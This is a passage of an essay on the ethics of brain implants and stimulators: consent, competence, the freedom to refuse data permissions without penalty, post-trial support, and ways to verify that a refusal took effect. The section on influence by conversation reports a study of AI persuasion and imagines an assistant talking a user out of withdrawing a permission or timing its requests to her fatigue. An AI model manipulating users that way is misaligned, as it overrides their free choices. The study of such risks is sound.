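They then imagine a "patient X", who has an implant to treat depression. Before the operation, she learns that its algorithm will adapt and is meant to act on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After several months, the algorithm begins stimulating the brain's dopamine reward circuits instead. She avoids a depressive episode, but becomes euphoric and impulsive and loses some self-control.

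Tesink and colleagues argue that Patient X's consent may not cover the treatment she received. A surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst may not also perform a non-urgent procedure for something else he notices during the operation. The comparison is persuasive, and it works equally well if the implant is only a tool, because Patient X still received a different kind of treatment from the one she agreed to.

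One objection is that the manufacturer and the doctor, not the device, have wronged the patient. Tesink and colleagues reply that the designer's control shrinks as the algorithm learns, and that the doctor doesn't choose the stimulation and may hear about it only afterwards. A doctor who could have switched the device off resembles a nurse who fails to stop a surgeon from carrying out an unwanted procedure. The nurse may be complicit and bear some responsibility, but the surgeon carried out the procedure.

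This overlooks that people chose, before the device was running, to let the algorithm reach the reward circuits. Patient X's doctor or the device's manufacturer could have restricted which parts of her brain it could stimulate, just as Martin's clinician limits his current. Tesink and colleagues consider making a device consult a doctor before certain actions, but answer that waiting could be harmful when a seizure or an acute episode is about to begin. That is a good reason not to rely on approvals, but a fixed limit involves no waiting. If nobody set one, patient X has a complaint against identifiable people, however unpredictable the algorithm later became.

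A stimulator that helps produce many of a person's intentions plays a role similar to that of the unconscious processes in her brain. If device and user merge into one agent, as has been suggested, then patient X's euphoria is no more a violation than an unwelcome memory. Oddly, she would then have less protection the more the device influenced her.

There are good reasons to resist this. Clinicians can reprogram Martin's stimulator from a tablet, but nobody can do that to a memory. A part of Martin that other people can reconfigure isn't fully his, even if it feels natural to him. Tesink and colleagues add that a person who interferes with her own mind implicitly waives any right against it, but a waiver means little if the stimulation has impaired her capacity to refuse.

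Tesink and colleagues also discuss a "hybrid" relationship, in which user and device act sometimes together and sometimes separately. Acting together normally requires each party to know what the other intends, and Martin can't know what an opaque algorithm is about to do. They accept that it would be hard to tell in a given case whether the two were acting as one, and warn that rights may then protect the mind too little or too much. They also limit their conclusion about merged agents to cases where no other person commits the infringement. Today's devices hardly meet that condition, because other people set their limits.

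### Feeling in control and being in control

Tesink and colleagues distinguish agency, the capacity to act, from the sense of agency, the experience of being the one who acts. The distinction is useful whichever view of devices is correct. In their example, an implant improves the movement of a woman with Parkinson's disease. Her agency has increased because she can do more than before, but her sense of agency has fallen because she feels alienated from the device and doesn't identify with it.

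A device can also affect a person's behaviour without that person complaining. The hypomanic patients whose families raised the alarm had no complaints about themselves, although the stimulation was affecting their behaviour. A copilot that completes its user's cursor movements could have a similar effect.

This is a problem for Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, who hold that what matters ethically about a changed identity is whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating. They are right that the patient remains the same individual, and that people also revise their picture of themselves after a divorce or a bereavement. But a patient with hypomania might well call the change liberating while he spends the family's savings. His experience is important evidence about his wellbeing, but it can't establish on its own that his judgement is sound.

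Feeling alienated isn't proof of impairment either. Martin might say that his stimulator makes him feel like a robot and that he wants it off, and still be able to explain what he would lose. Doctors usually assess competence by asking whether a patient understands the relevant facts, sees how they apply to him, can weigh the options and can communicate a choice, none of which requires him to feel like his old self.

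### Asking in more than one state

The simplest precaution is to ask the patient the same question at different stimulator settings. Pugh and colleagues explain why this matters more with stimulators than with tablets. A patient on tablets decides several times a day whether to take the next one, often when the last has worn off, and so regularly experiences life without the drug. A stimulator runs continuously unless the patient acts to stop it, and he usually decides whether to do so while the stimulation is affecting him.

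If Martin gives the same answer at both ends of his range, his doctor can be fairly confident that the current isn't responsible for it. She should also record the current during each conversation, because an adaptive device can change it within minutes. Otherwise she might see him in the same state at both appointments.

But the unstimulated state isn't a neutral baseline. Without stimulation, Martin may be stiff, frightened and low, and stopping it completely risks withdrawal. The effects of stimulation can also outlast it. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient with no personal or family history of bipolar disorder whose mania continued long after stimulation stopped. Asking Martin twice may also produce two different answers, with no rule for choosing between them.

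Lowering the current within the tested range avoids some of the danger. When his answers conflict, it makes sense to give more weight to the one he gives in the state in which he reasons better, whether or not that state is his "natural" one. If he reasons equally well in both, he is probably just torn between two bad options, and his doctor should treat him like any other patient who keeps changing his mind.

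### Deciding in advance

Martin could also write an advance directive before problems arise. It might state that he accepts some impulsiveness in return for being able to walk, but doesn't want to stay at a setting that leads him to gamble. If he later became incompetent, his doctors could consult the directive rather than guess what he would have wanted.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a document should outweigh what a person wants now. Ronald Dworkin argued that people have a right to shape their lives as a whole, so a competent earlier decision should govern even if the person with dementia seems content. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors owe their care to the person in front of them, whose interests may have changed in ways that person couldn't have foreseen. Her point applies especially to stimulation, because Martin writes his directive without knowing what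 it is like to live with the device and may not mention the change that matters most. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of research on family carers, includes an interview study in which patients and carers seemed to have limited awareness that personality change was a risk.

A directive can go further and tell others to overrule the person who wrote it. Many people with bipolar disorder recognise that they make bad decisions when manic. In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed comments from 565 people with the disorder in Britain, and 82% supported "self-binding" directives, which ask for treatment during a future episode even if the writer objects at the time. Leentjens's patient had a similar arrangement, since he agreed to be committed before the mania returned.

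But somebody has to decide when the directive applies, and they may be wrong. If Martin buys an expensive bicycle, he may be hypomanic, or he may be happy that he can cycle again. A directive that treats spending as a symptom could override a sound decision because of a fear he had years ago. Programming the rule into the stimulator would be even worse, because the device would then ignore his commands based on its own estimate of his mood.

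Self-binding is also easier to defend when it authorises a temporary reduction to a tested setting than when it keeps stimulation going over the patient's protests. Suppose Leentjens's patient had demanded on the ward that the doctors turn the stimulator off. They could have refused, citing his earlier, competent choice. But reducing the stimulation would probably have returned him to the state in which they trusted his judgement, and they could then have asked him again. He would have been bedridden for a while, but the doctors could have reversed the change. Granting a manic patient's demand for more current offers no such check, because it may make his judgement worse.

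### A trusted second person

Relatives sometimes notice a change before the patient does. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports similar concerns among trial researchers about patients who don't recognise that their mental state is harming them. So Martin might name his wife as someone who can call the clinic, or even authorise a change if he can't.

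However, she has to live with the result. In the interview study on awareness of the risk, personality changes affected carers directly, although stimulation made some patients more like the person they had been before the illness. A wife who spends all day with an irritable husband has good reason to want the current lowered, but equally good reason to want it raised if a lower current means she must lift him out of bed. She may honestly believe that a setting is good for him when it is only more bearable for her.

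It helps if the person who raises the alarm isn't the one who makes the decision. Martin's wife could trigger an appointment within a day or two, and a clinician who doesn't live with the consequences would then assess him at more than one device setting. The clinic needs a check too, because, as Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert note, patients can skip a tablet on their own but depend on their doctors to program the device. A second opinion from another centre would protect Martin from a team that is reluctant to give up on its own treatment. The next section covers what happens when others want to remove an implant and the user wants to keep it.

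### Influence by conversation

No device stimulates Ruth's brain, but she does talk to an assistant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such systems can change people's minds. The preprint, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford University and other institutions, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 15 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again.

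The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. It also did better than professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

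When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about beliefs but less so about refusals, because if an assistant talks Ruth out of withdrawing a permission, the permission stays in place after the argument's effect fades. She also talks to the assistant every day, and the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

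The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster, than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing which claims were false. Ruth would be at an even greater disadvantage than the participants, because each reply takes her more effort. When she asks to withdraw a permission, the assistant should withdraw it first and keep any explanation of what she will lose to a sentence or two.

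Tesink and colleagues cite a definition of violating mental integrity as interfering with a person's mind "through non-rational means". Argument would normally fall outside this definition, since the listener can examine the reasons and reject them. Making more claims than anyone has time to check comes closer to meeting it, although Ruth's sister can still read the conversation afterwards, which she couldn't do with a change in current.

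The AI in these experiments worked from text alone, without brain or body signals. Researchers have used such signals to choose between messages. In 2012 Emily Falk and colleagues scanned smokers while they watched advertisements from three anti-smoking campaigns. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex predicted which campaign would bring the most calls to a telephone quitline, and the smokers' own predictions did not. That experiment used a small group's brain activity to predict a population's response. Ruth would be concerned about an assistant that adjusts its argument to her own signals as she listens, or waits to ask for a permission until her implant's recordings suggest that she is tired. To measure the added risk, researchers could run the same AI on the same topics and give it the listener's signals in a random half of the conversations.

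## When is a person free to refuse without penalty?

Even if Ruth's judgement is sound and no assistant has talked her round, she may still agree to something because she would lose too much by refusing. A refusal is "unencumbered" if the person loses nothing beyond the refused function itself. If Ruth stops her assistant from reading her email, it can no longer find her appointment letters, but that is part of the function she refused. If the company also switches off her synthetic voice, her refusal is encumbered, because she has lost something unrelated to email.

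In symbols, let D be everything that cannot work without a given permission, and L everything she loses by refusing it. Her refusal is unencumbered when:

L ⊆ D

In other words, she loses only what depended on the permission. L can include functions of the device, but also a job, insurance cover, repairs or a copy of her own data. Martin's stimulator passes this test because when he presses "pause", he loses the adaptive adjustments and keeps the constant current.

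D is the weak point, because companies decide which parts of a product depend on which. An engineer could make a speech implant check a cloud account every morning before it starts, and the user's voice would then depend on that account. D therefore has to describe a device that someone could reasonably have built, which may differ from the one Ruth has. People will argue about what is reasonable, especially when the alternative costs more, but without this standard a company could justify any penalty by rewriting its software.

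### A voice that depends on cloud storage

Suppose the manufacturer of Ruth's implant changes its terms so that the implant produces speech only if she lets the company store her neural recordings on its servers. She would lose a great deal by refusing. The first participant in Paradromics' speech trial already uses an implant to talk, send text messages and make phone calls.

The company could have several reasons for the new terms, and they don't all justify the same loss.

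| Reason for storing recordings | What it actually requires | What Ruth should lose if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder runs on the company's servers | Sending the signal and processing it, then discarding it | Nothing |
| The decoder needs regular recalibration | Recent recordings, which could stay on a computer at home | Nothing, unless she refuses home storage too and has to calibrate more often |
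| The company wants to find faults early | Electrode measurements and error logs | Some remote fault-finding, so repairs may be slower |
| The company wants better decoders for everyone | Long-term storage of many people's recordings | Nothing |

Running the decoder at home is realistic, since Casey Harrell's runs on computers beside him. (His researchers do keep recordings, but for research.)

The company's best argument concerns the last row of the table. Ruth's decoder may work well because earlier users shared their recordings, and with so few implants in the world, a few refusals could slow progress for the next person with ALS. This is a good reason to ask her to share hers, and perhaps to pay her. It doesn't justify taking away her voice if she refuses, because her decoder would work just as well today without her recordings.

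Price differences are harder to judge. If processing data at home requires a more expensive computer, the company can fairly ask someone to cover the difference. A monthly "privacy fee" that covers no extra cost is a penalty, and so is a discount for sharing data if Ruth can't afford the full price.

In *Mind Your Mind*, a guide for buyers of consumer headsets, Lyreskog, Chneiweiss and colleagues (2026) apply much the same test. They say users should be able to withdraw consent at any time without being penalised or losing the device's basic functions. They advise caution if a company puts every permission behind a single "I Accept" button, or tells customers that the product will stop working unless they share data. This is only advice, and it works best before the purchase. Ruth could not switch as easily as someone who dislikes a headband's terms, because she would need brain surgery to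 change supplier.

### What headset companies allow

The Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, has done the most thorough check of consumer companies. For its 2024 report *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Jared Genser, Stephen Damianos and Yuste read the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies whose products people can buy without a doctor. They compared the documents with international privacy standards on matters such as data sharing, users' rights and security.

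All but one of the 30 companies appeared to have access to users' neural data with no meaningful limits. According to Crawford (2026), in an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, two thirds can share the data with third parties and two companies sell it directly. Only 14 let users delete their data, and just over half explicitly let them withdraw consent to its processing. Some companies offered these rights only to customers in the European Union.

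The review covered only companies' written policies. A company might delete a customer's recordings on request without having promised to, or promise to and not do it. The foundation also campaigns for neural data laws, but anyone can check its reading of the documents. The review is good evidence that many customers have no stated right to leave with their data. A former Chilean senator had to go to his country's Supreme Court to make the headset company Emotiv delete his data.

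A more direct test of whether people can refuse without penalty would be to buy all 30 devices, refuse every optional permission and list what stops working. This would be cheap compared with most research on brain data and would reveal penalties that the policies don't mention.

### Employers, schools and insurers

A customer can choose not to wear an EEG headband, but it is harder to refuse one from an employer or a teacher. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* filmed a Chinese primary school where pupils wore headbands made by BrainCo, a company that claimed to measure their attention. Teachers could see the results. Crawford writes that pupils and parents couldn't, though other accounts say that parents also received scores. The programme ended soon after the video appeared.

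A ten-year-old would probably have found it very hard to refuse. She would have been the only child in the room without a headband, in front of the teacher who marks her work. Lyreskog and colleagues want schools to get a parent's consent and the child's own agreement, and to ask the child again during use. Asking again helps only if she can answer privately and do the same lesson without the device.

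Employers have used EEG too. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2018 that workers at several Chinese companies wore sensor caps meant to detect fatigue and strong emotions. Truck drivers and miners in several countries have worn EEG headbands that warn of drowsiness. Emotiv has tested earphones that estimate office workers' attention and suggest breaks. The initial plan was to make the data anonymous or show them only to the employee. Crawford doubts this would last, and notes that Emotiv's chief executive expected workplace brain tracking to be fairly common within five years.

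The case for monitoring is strongest when a tired worker could kill someone. If a mine requires every driver of a 200-tonne truck to show that he is awake, it can fairly stop a driver who refuses from driving the truck. But dismissing him when he could load the truck or work in the depot goes further than safety requires. The company should also accept a reaction test or a camera in place of a monitoring headband if either works as well. An office worker who refuses to wear a headband endangers nobody, so her employer has no comparable reason to penalize her.

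All this assumes that the devices work. Erler and Müller point out that a headset that correctly detects concentration may still not show whether a worker is concentrating on her job or her phone. It may also appear to improve attention simply because people know that someone is watching. Muscle movements easily disrupt consumer headsets, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, so an employee who chews gum could score worse than one who is daydreaming. Lyreskog and colleagues suggest asking the employer for a written guarantee that it will use the data only for immediate safety, and never for rankings or career decisions. But employees who feel unable to refuse the headband may also be afraid to demand a guarantee.

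Insurers already make some discounts and payments depend on bodily monitoring. In 2018 the American life insurer John Hancock extended to all its policies a programme that rewards tracked exercise. Customers can decline to share their data, but then they miss the discounts. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for a breathing machine for sleep apnoea only if the patient soon shows regular use, defined as at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day period. It has a legitimate interest in not paying for unused machines, but a patient can prove regular use by handing over a memory card, without sending data continuously.

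The armed forces are an extreme case because soldiers are expected to obey orders. Erler and Müller think pressure to accept invasive interfaces is more relevant there than in civilian jobs, at least for now.

### When everyone else says yes

People can also face pressure to accept a system when no one threatens a penalty. Imagine ten translators who each finish 10 pages a day. Nine accept an AI system that monitors their attention and has access to all their files, and each now finishes 15 pages. The tenth refuses. The average rises to 14.5 pages, and the agency makes that the daily target. The tenth translator works as well as before, but she is now 4.5 pages short of the target.

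By the definition above, her slower pace isn't a penalty, because the extra speed is what she gave up by refusing. Losing her job would be a penalty, but the agency could say it dismissed her for missing the target, not for refusing. A promise from the software company would therefore not be enough to protect her. The agency would have to set targets that someone without the system can meet, or the translators would have to agree on limits together.

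D. Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, reportedly predicted at TED 2026 that the holdouts will give in. This is believable for software assistants, since many people who never wanted a smartphone now own one because it is hard to bank or park without one. It is much less believable for brain implants. The people who have them are mostly severely disabled, and nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at office work. Even if Phoenix is right, people giving in wouldn't show that they were free to refuse. Holdouts also sometimes win, as in the Chinese school programme, particularly when many people object at once.

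### A refusal in the laboratory

Galen Buckwalter's dispute with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) tests the distinction between losing a function and being penalised. Antena 3's *Ale cui sunt gândurile tale?*, a Romanian report relaying the *New York Times*, describes the case. Buckwalter is 70 and has been almost completely paralysed from the chest down since he was 16. In January 2024 surgeons placed six chips in his brain for a study run by Caltech and the University of Southern California. The consent form told him to expect no direct benefit. He went to the laboratory twice a week for two years.

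With a doctoral student, Sean Darcy, he created a program that turns the firing of his neurons into musical notes. He plays in a punk band and wanted to use the recordings in a song, but one of the lead researchers told him he couldn't have them.

Some months later the researchers asked him to sign a new consent form, which they presented as a formality. He refused, and in September he wrote to Richard Andersen, who runs the study, asking that participants be allowed to copy their data, sell them and give them to other studies. On 31 March he received another document in reply, which he called the "form from hell". It stated that participants give their data to the researchers and no longer own them, and that anyone with reservations shouldn't take part.

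In October, with help from lawyers working for free, he asked to meet the ethics boards of both universities. The chair of Caltech's board, Ralph Adolphs, answered that his sessions would stop until he signed the form or both sides agreed on another. Adolphs wrote that the pause was meant to protect the participant's rights and was "not a penalty". Amar Ujala (2026), an Indian newspaper, dates the suspension to the end of October.

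Adolphs is right that an ethics board shouldn't let researchers record from the brain of a man who has rejected the consent form. But the disputed clause is about what happens to the recordings afterwards, and the researchers could run the same sessions and still give him a copy. According to Antena 3, participants in some other studies have received theirs without difficulty. So the loss of the sessions falls outside D, whatever the board intended.

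Under the study's rules, if the researchers exclude the participant, surgeons have to remove his chips in another operation. Caltech hasn't excluded him, and Adolphs hopes for a solution in the coming year, but a person can't negotiate freely when he knows that a disagreement over data could lead to brain surgery.

Caltech has respectable arguments for its position on the data themselves. The signals come from Buckwalter's brain, but recording them took other people's equipment and work. Adolphs worries that someone could leak or misread the recordings, or that an insurer could use them to refuse cover. These are reasons to warn a participant, and perhaps to limit commercial use by agreement, but they don't justify Buckwalter losing his place in the study for asking. Adolphs himself expects practice to change, partly because AI could help participants use what he calls a gigantic quantity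 of numbers.

His case may be unusual mainly because he objected. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that agreements for implant trials typically bar participants from obtaining their own data.

### When the support ends

Buckwalter's implant had no everyday use outside the laboratory. People who rely on a device at home can lose much more, even if they have refused nothing.

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication or get somewhere safe. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook describe how she came to feel that the device was part of her and regained confidence in ordinary life. The company, NeuroVista, ran out of money. Leggett and her husband tried to find a way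 to buy the implant, but surgeons removed it two years after the operation, against her will according to Entrevue's *Brain implants in trials*.

Gilbert and his co-authors argue that the removal may have violated her human rights. A later claim that she sued is unconfirmed, and Entrevue's account doesn't mention a lawsuit.

She could in principle refuse to have the implant removed, since doctors can't normally operate on a competent adult who says no. But she had no way to keep it working. With no company behind it, nobody would replace its battery, repair it or tell a surgeon how to deal with a fault, and an unsupported implant can become dangerous. She agreed to the surgery against her will, because other people's decisions had left her to choose between losing the implant and keeping one that would stop working.

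In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that more than 350 people had implants made by Second Sight, a California company, when it stopped supporting them. Its Argus II device gave some blind people a crude form of vision by sending images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina. Regulators had approved it in Europe and the United States, so its users weren't all trial volunteers. Second Sight had dismissed most of its staff in 2020, and some users found out only when they needed help. One man's doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan but couldn't get advice from the company on whether it was safe. Another user's device broke, and he got his vision back only because he found a spare part through other patients.

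Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed in a diving accident in 2010, was the first person to test a brain implant designed to restore hand movement. When funding ran short during the trial, the researchers told him that surgeons would have to remove the device and put it back once the money arrived, which would have meant two more brain operations. Entrevue reports that he was able to keep it. Surgeons did remove it in 2021, after an infection developed where the cable entered his scalp, and he lost the arm movement he had regained.

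### A right to continue

Because of cases like these, a right to refuse needs to come with a right to continued support. Suppose Ruth has an absolute right to refuse cloud storage, but the manufacturer may stop supporting her implant whenever it likes. It can accept her refusal, then announce a month later that it is ending support for her model. She would have to prove that it did so because she refused. If the company has to maintain her implant whether or not she agrees to cloud storage, it can't pressure her by threatening to stop.

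Burkhart and other trial volunteers have tried to write down what such a right would include. He founded the BCI Pioneers Coalition in 2022, and on 10 November 2026 it published *OUR BCI*, a set of recommendations in 13 areas. The recommendations grew out of a year of online discussions, with help from the sociologist Amanda van Beinum and the law professor Jennifer Chandler. Burkhart and Buckwalter are among the four lead participants.

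The volunteers want researchers to consider letting people keep using an implant that helps them, rather than automatically switching it off or removing it when a study ends. According to Minfin (2026), a Ukrainian financial news site, they also want agreement in advance for each trial on who will maintain the device, who will pay and what happens if the study ends early. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that researchers should maintain implants for a "reasonable period" after a trial, give people plenty of time to prepare for removal and set aside money to support them through it.

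The recommendations treat brain recordings as the participant's personal information and researchers as their custodians. Participants should be able to access the recordings at any time and show them to their own doctors. The coalition accepts some confidentiality agreements, for example to protect trade secrets, but none that stops a participant from talking to a doctor, lawyer, regulator or ethics board, or from reporting a safety problem. Burkhart says strict agreements are uncommon in these trials and that he wants to keep it that way.

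The volunteers ask to be paid more than travel expenses. Burkhart spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory, which he calls "easily a part-time job", and he thinks some participants should be co-authors of the resulting papers. But if Ruth comes to depend on fair pay, leaving the trial will cost her an income. Paying her after each session minimizes this loss, while a large bonus for finishing would make it expensive to leave halfway.

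The recommendations aren't binding, only six coalition members took part, and "reasonable period" could mean six months or ten years. The document is a first version, with revisions planned every two years. It is intended to lead to a binding code of practice, and The Record reports plans to use it as a template for an addendum to consent forms. An addendum could make a difference soonest, because a promise in a signed form is harder to forget when the grant runs out.

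Lawyers and ethicists have reached similar conclusions for other reasons. In *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance*, Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) argue for guaranteed access to maintenance because people who benefit from their implants routinely lose programming, follow-up and replacement parts when a study ends. *Brain Pioneers and Moral Entanglement* (2025) bases the duty on the relationship between researchers and participants. Participants trust researchers with access to their brains and to otherwise private information, and this closeness gives researchers and funders special obligations, including a duty to provide continued access to a beneficial device.

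The main objection to a duty of support is cost. If support cost $15,000 per person per year, an invented figure, five years for 20 people would cost $1.5 million. That would be enough to stop a small university team from starting a trial, and then nobody would benefit. A duty without an end date would be even harder to fund, and parts eventually become impossible to obtain. These are good reasons to set a fixed period, ask funders to share the cost, and raise the money before the first operation. A bankrupt company can't keep its promise of support, but money in a separate fund and technical documents deposited with someone else would still be available.

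A right to continue also can't oblige anyone to keep an unsafe device running. Burkhart's infected implant had to come out, whatever he wanted.

### Conditions that a trial may impose

Someone who runs a trial could object that all this makes refusal too easy. An experimental implant may cause infections, seizures or injuries that nobody has predicted, and researchers can protect participants only by monitoring them. If Ruth refuses every check-up and every fault report, the researchers would be irresponsible to carry on as before.

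This objection is correct, and the definition of unencumbered refusal can accommodate it. Safe operation of an experimental device depends on some monitoring, so a participant who refuses all of it can fairly lose the use of the device, or at least its riskier functions. If Martin won't let his clinic see any of his stimulator's records, his doctor can switch off the adaptive mode and leave him on constant stimulation, but she shouldn't cancel his other Parkinson's treatment. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Ethical Challenges of Human Research with Neural Devices* similarly states that patients should understand that joining a study is voluntary and won't jeopardise their clinical care, and that they should be able to discuss it with an investigator other than their own surgeon.

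But a company can use "safety" to justify collecting more data than safety requires. The company needs electrical measurements from Ruth's implant to notice a failing electrode, and somebody needs to look at her scalp to notice an infection. Neither requires the text of her messages to Dina. A fair condition specifies the danger, limits collection to data that help detect it, and ends when the danger does. Ruth also has to hear about the condition before surgery, while she can still refuse it without already having an implant in her head.

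A trial has more reason to limit a participant's right to delete her data than any of her other rights. If 20 people received an implant, and the four who developed infections left and erased their records, the published result would be no infections in 16 people instead of four in 20. The next volunteers would then agree to surgery based on a false figure. American trials of medical devices therefore keep the data collected up to the day a person withdraws. Researchers can justify keeping the record of an infection, but they would find it much harder to justify using the same person's brain recordings to train a commercial decoder after she has left.

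## How can a person check that a refusal has taken effect?

Suppose the manufacturer of Ruth's implant lets her refuse recording without penalty. She turns recording off, and a grey icon appears on her phone. The manufacturer's software displays that icon, so Ruth can only believe it if she trusts the same system whose recording she refused. A refusal is "verifiable" if Ruth, or someone she trusts, can check that it took effect without relying on that system's own reports.

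Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that users can't observe how a system interprets their neural signals, a problem they call "verification asymmetry". A person who types can see at once whether the right letter appeared, but the user of a brain-computer interface has no such check. The system may also act within milliseconds, before she can take anything back. Some signals, such as a passing emotional reaction, are involuntary, so she can't decide to withhold them.

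The point about feedback is too strong for decoded text, because Harrell could read his sentences and judge whether they were right. It does hold for anything the software infers but doesn't display. If Ruth's implant also estimated how tired she was, she couldn't tell from the screen. When text stops appearing after she refuses, she knows the output has stopped, but not whether the electrodes are still recording.

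### Four claims that need different proof

A company that confirms Ruth's refusal may be claiming any of four things:

1. Sensing has stopped, so the device collects no new signals.
2. Acting has stopped, so the assistant sends, buys and changes nothing more.
3. The company has deleted her stored data, including copies and backups.
4. Its trained models no longer use what they learned from her data.

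A refusal can take effect in one respect and not in others. For example, a keyword lock on an inner-speech decoder stops the output while sensing continues, and a company can erase every recording but keep the decoder it trained on them.

Acting is the easiest to check, because actions leave traces with other people. Ruth can get a statement from her bank, and her sister can ring the pharmacy. They should also look for tasks the assistant has already set up. If it scheduled a payment for Friday and Ruth tells the assistant to stop on Tuesday, the bank may still pay. Cancelling the assistant's login at the bank is better than telling the assistant to stop, because the bank will then reject the assistant's instructions and can confirm that it is rejecting them.

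No single method proves all four claims.

| Means of proof | Sensing stopped | Acting stopped | Stored data deleted | Models no longer use the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or unpowering the device | Yes, for that device | Only for actions that need the device | No | No |
| Hardware switch | Yes, for the sensor it disconnects | No, unless it also cuts off the assistant | No | No |
| Indicator light | Only if it shares the sensor's power supply | No | No | No |
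| Magnet over an implant | Not in general | Yes, for the functions the magnet suspends | No | No |
| Signed software report | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Tamper-evident log | Partly | Yes, for actions that reached the log | Partly | No |
| Outside audit | On the day of the audit | On the day of the audit | For the copies auditors can find | Only with access to the training process |

### Seeing that a device is off

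A person who puts her EEG headband in a drawer can tell without an expert that it isn't recording anyone's brain. Implants are harder to check. Kunz and colleagues recorded their participants through a cable attached to a connector that passes through the skin, so anyone in the room could unplug the cable and see that no new signals could reach the computer. A wireless implant like Ruth's has no such cable. An engineer with a radio receiver could confirm that it isn't transmitting now, but it might store data and send them later.

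For most people, going back to cables through the skin wouldn't be worth the risk of infection, which cost Burkhart his implant. A better compromise is to put the switch in the external unit that receives the implant's signals. Cutting that unit's power proves that nothing is passing through it, though the electrodes may still be active. If the implant can also connect directly to a phone, cutting the unit's power proves much less.

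Ruth can check an indicator light without using her hands. The light is trustworthy only if it shares a power supply with the sensor, so that the sensor can't run while the light is off. In 2013 Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway showed that software could turn on the camera in some older MacBooks without turning on its light. The light and camera were wired together in a way that looked safe, but the researchers bypassed this by reprogramming the camera's controller.

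When a doctor holds a magnet over a pacemaker, the device usually stops responding to the patient's own heartbeats and paces at a fixed rate, such as 85 beats a minute on many Medtronic models. The doctor can confirm the change with an electrocardiogram, without the manufacturer's software. A magnet over an implanted defibrillator usually suspends its shocks but not its pacing. Normal functions generally return when the doctor removes the magnet.

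A brain implant could copy several features of the magnet response. It works without a password or a network connection, it switches the device to a known state, and someone other than the manufacturer can often observe the result. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant already stops stimulating for as long as a magnet is held over it. But a magnet doesn't erase recordings, doctors can program some heart devices to ignore it, and Ruth couldn't hold one in place. The response is also easy to trigger by accident. In 2021 doctors reported that an iPhone 12, which contains magnets for charging, had suspended a patient's defibrillator when they held it near his chest.

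### Signed reports, logs and audits

A method called remote attestation can offer better evidence than an icon. A protected chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the program a device has loaded and signs it with a secret key. Another device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a published version. An app on Ruth's sister's phone could do this every morning. If the published version contains no code for uploading recordings, a matching fingerprint is good evidence that the device isn't uploading any.

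The evidence is reliable only if someone competent has read the published code and the device keeps running that code after the check. The hardware must also be uncompromised. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that future neurotechnology will combine chips from many suppliers, and that a compromised part could copy a user's data or alter the output. This could happen even while the software's fingerprint remained correct. Finally, the secret key must not leak. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted such keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. It required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment.

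A tamper-evident log records what happened over time. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of everything before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n)

Here H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and even a small change in the text changes the code. If the company later removes "uploaded recording, Tuesday 14:05", every code from that point on changes. Ruth's sister only has to keep the latest code somewhere the company can't reach. Without that copy, the company could rewrite the log and recalculate every code.

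The log can't prove that its entries are true or that the software recorded every upload. Ruth's sister can check the assistant's logged actions against bank statements and phone bills, and a payment that appears only on the statement means the log is incomplete. No outside party keeps a similar record of what the implant sensed. The closest substitute is the household's internet router, which can show how much data left the house but usually not what the data contained.

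Auditors can inspect a company's servers and backup procedures, which Ruth and her sister can't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose independent bodies with expertise in neuroscience, AI and clinical assessment, along with standard tests and continuous monitoring that users can see and regulators can access. Continuous monitoring is important because the company may update its software the day after an audit. To test a refusal, auditors could also pose as customers, upload distinctive recordings, ask the company to delete them, and look for them on its servers a month later. Any recording they found would prove that the deletion had failed, though finding none would only make a failure less likely.

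### The arithmetic of a mental keyword

A mental keyword, such as the password that Kunz and colleagues tested, is meant to let a person refuse decoding by default. A bioethicist told The New York Times (2025) that the method would give patients more power over what they share "if implemented faithfully". The user can't tell from the screen whether it has been. Even a faithfully implemented system may unlock when she hasn't thought the word, and the published accuracy figure is easy to misread when judging the risk of such false unlocks.

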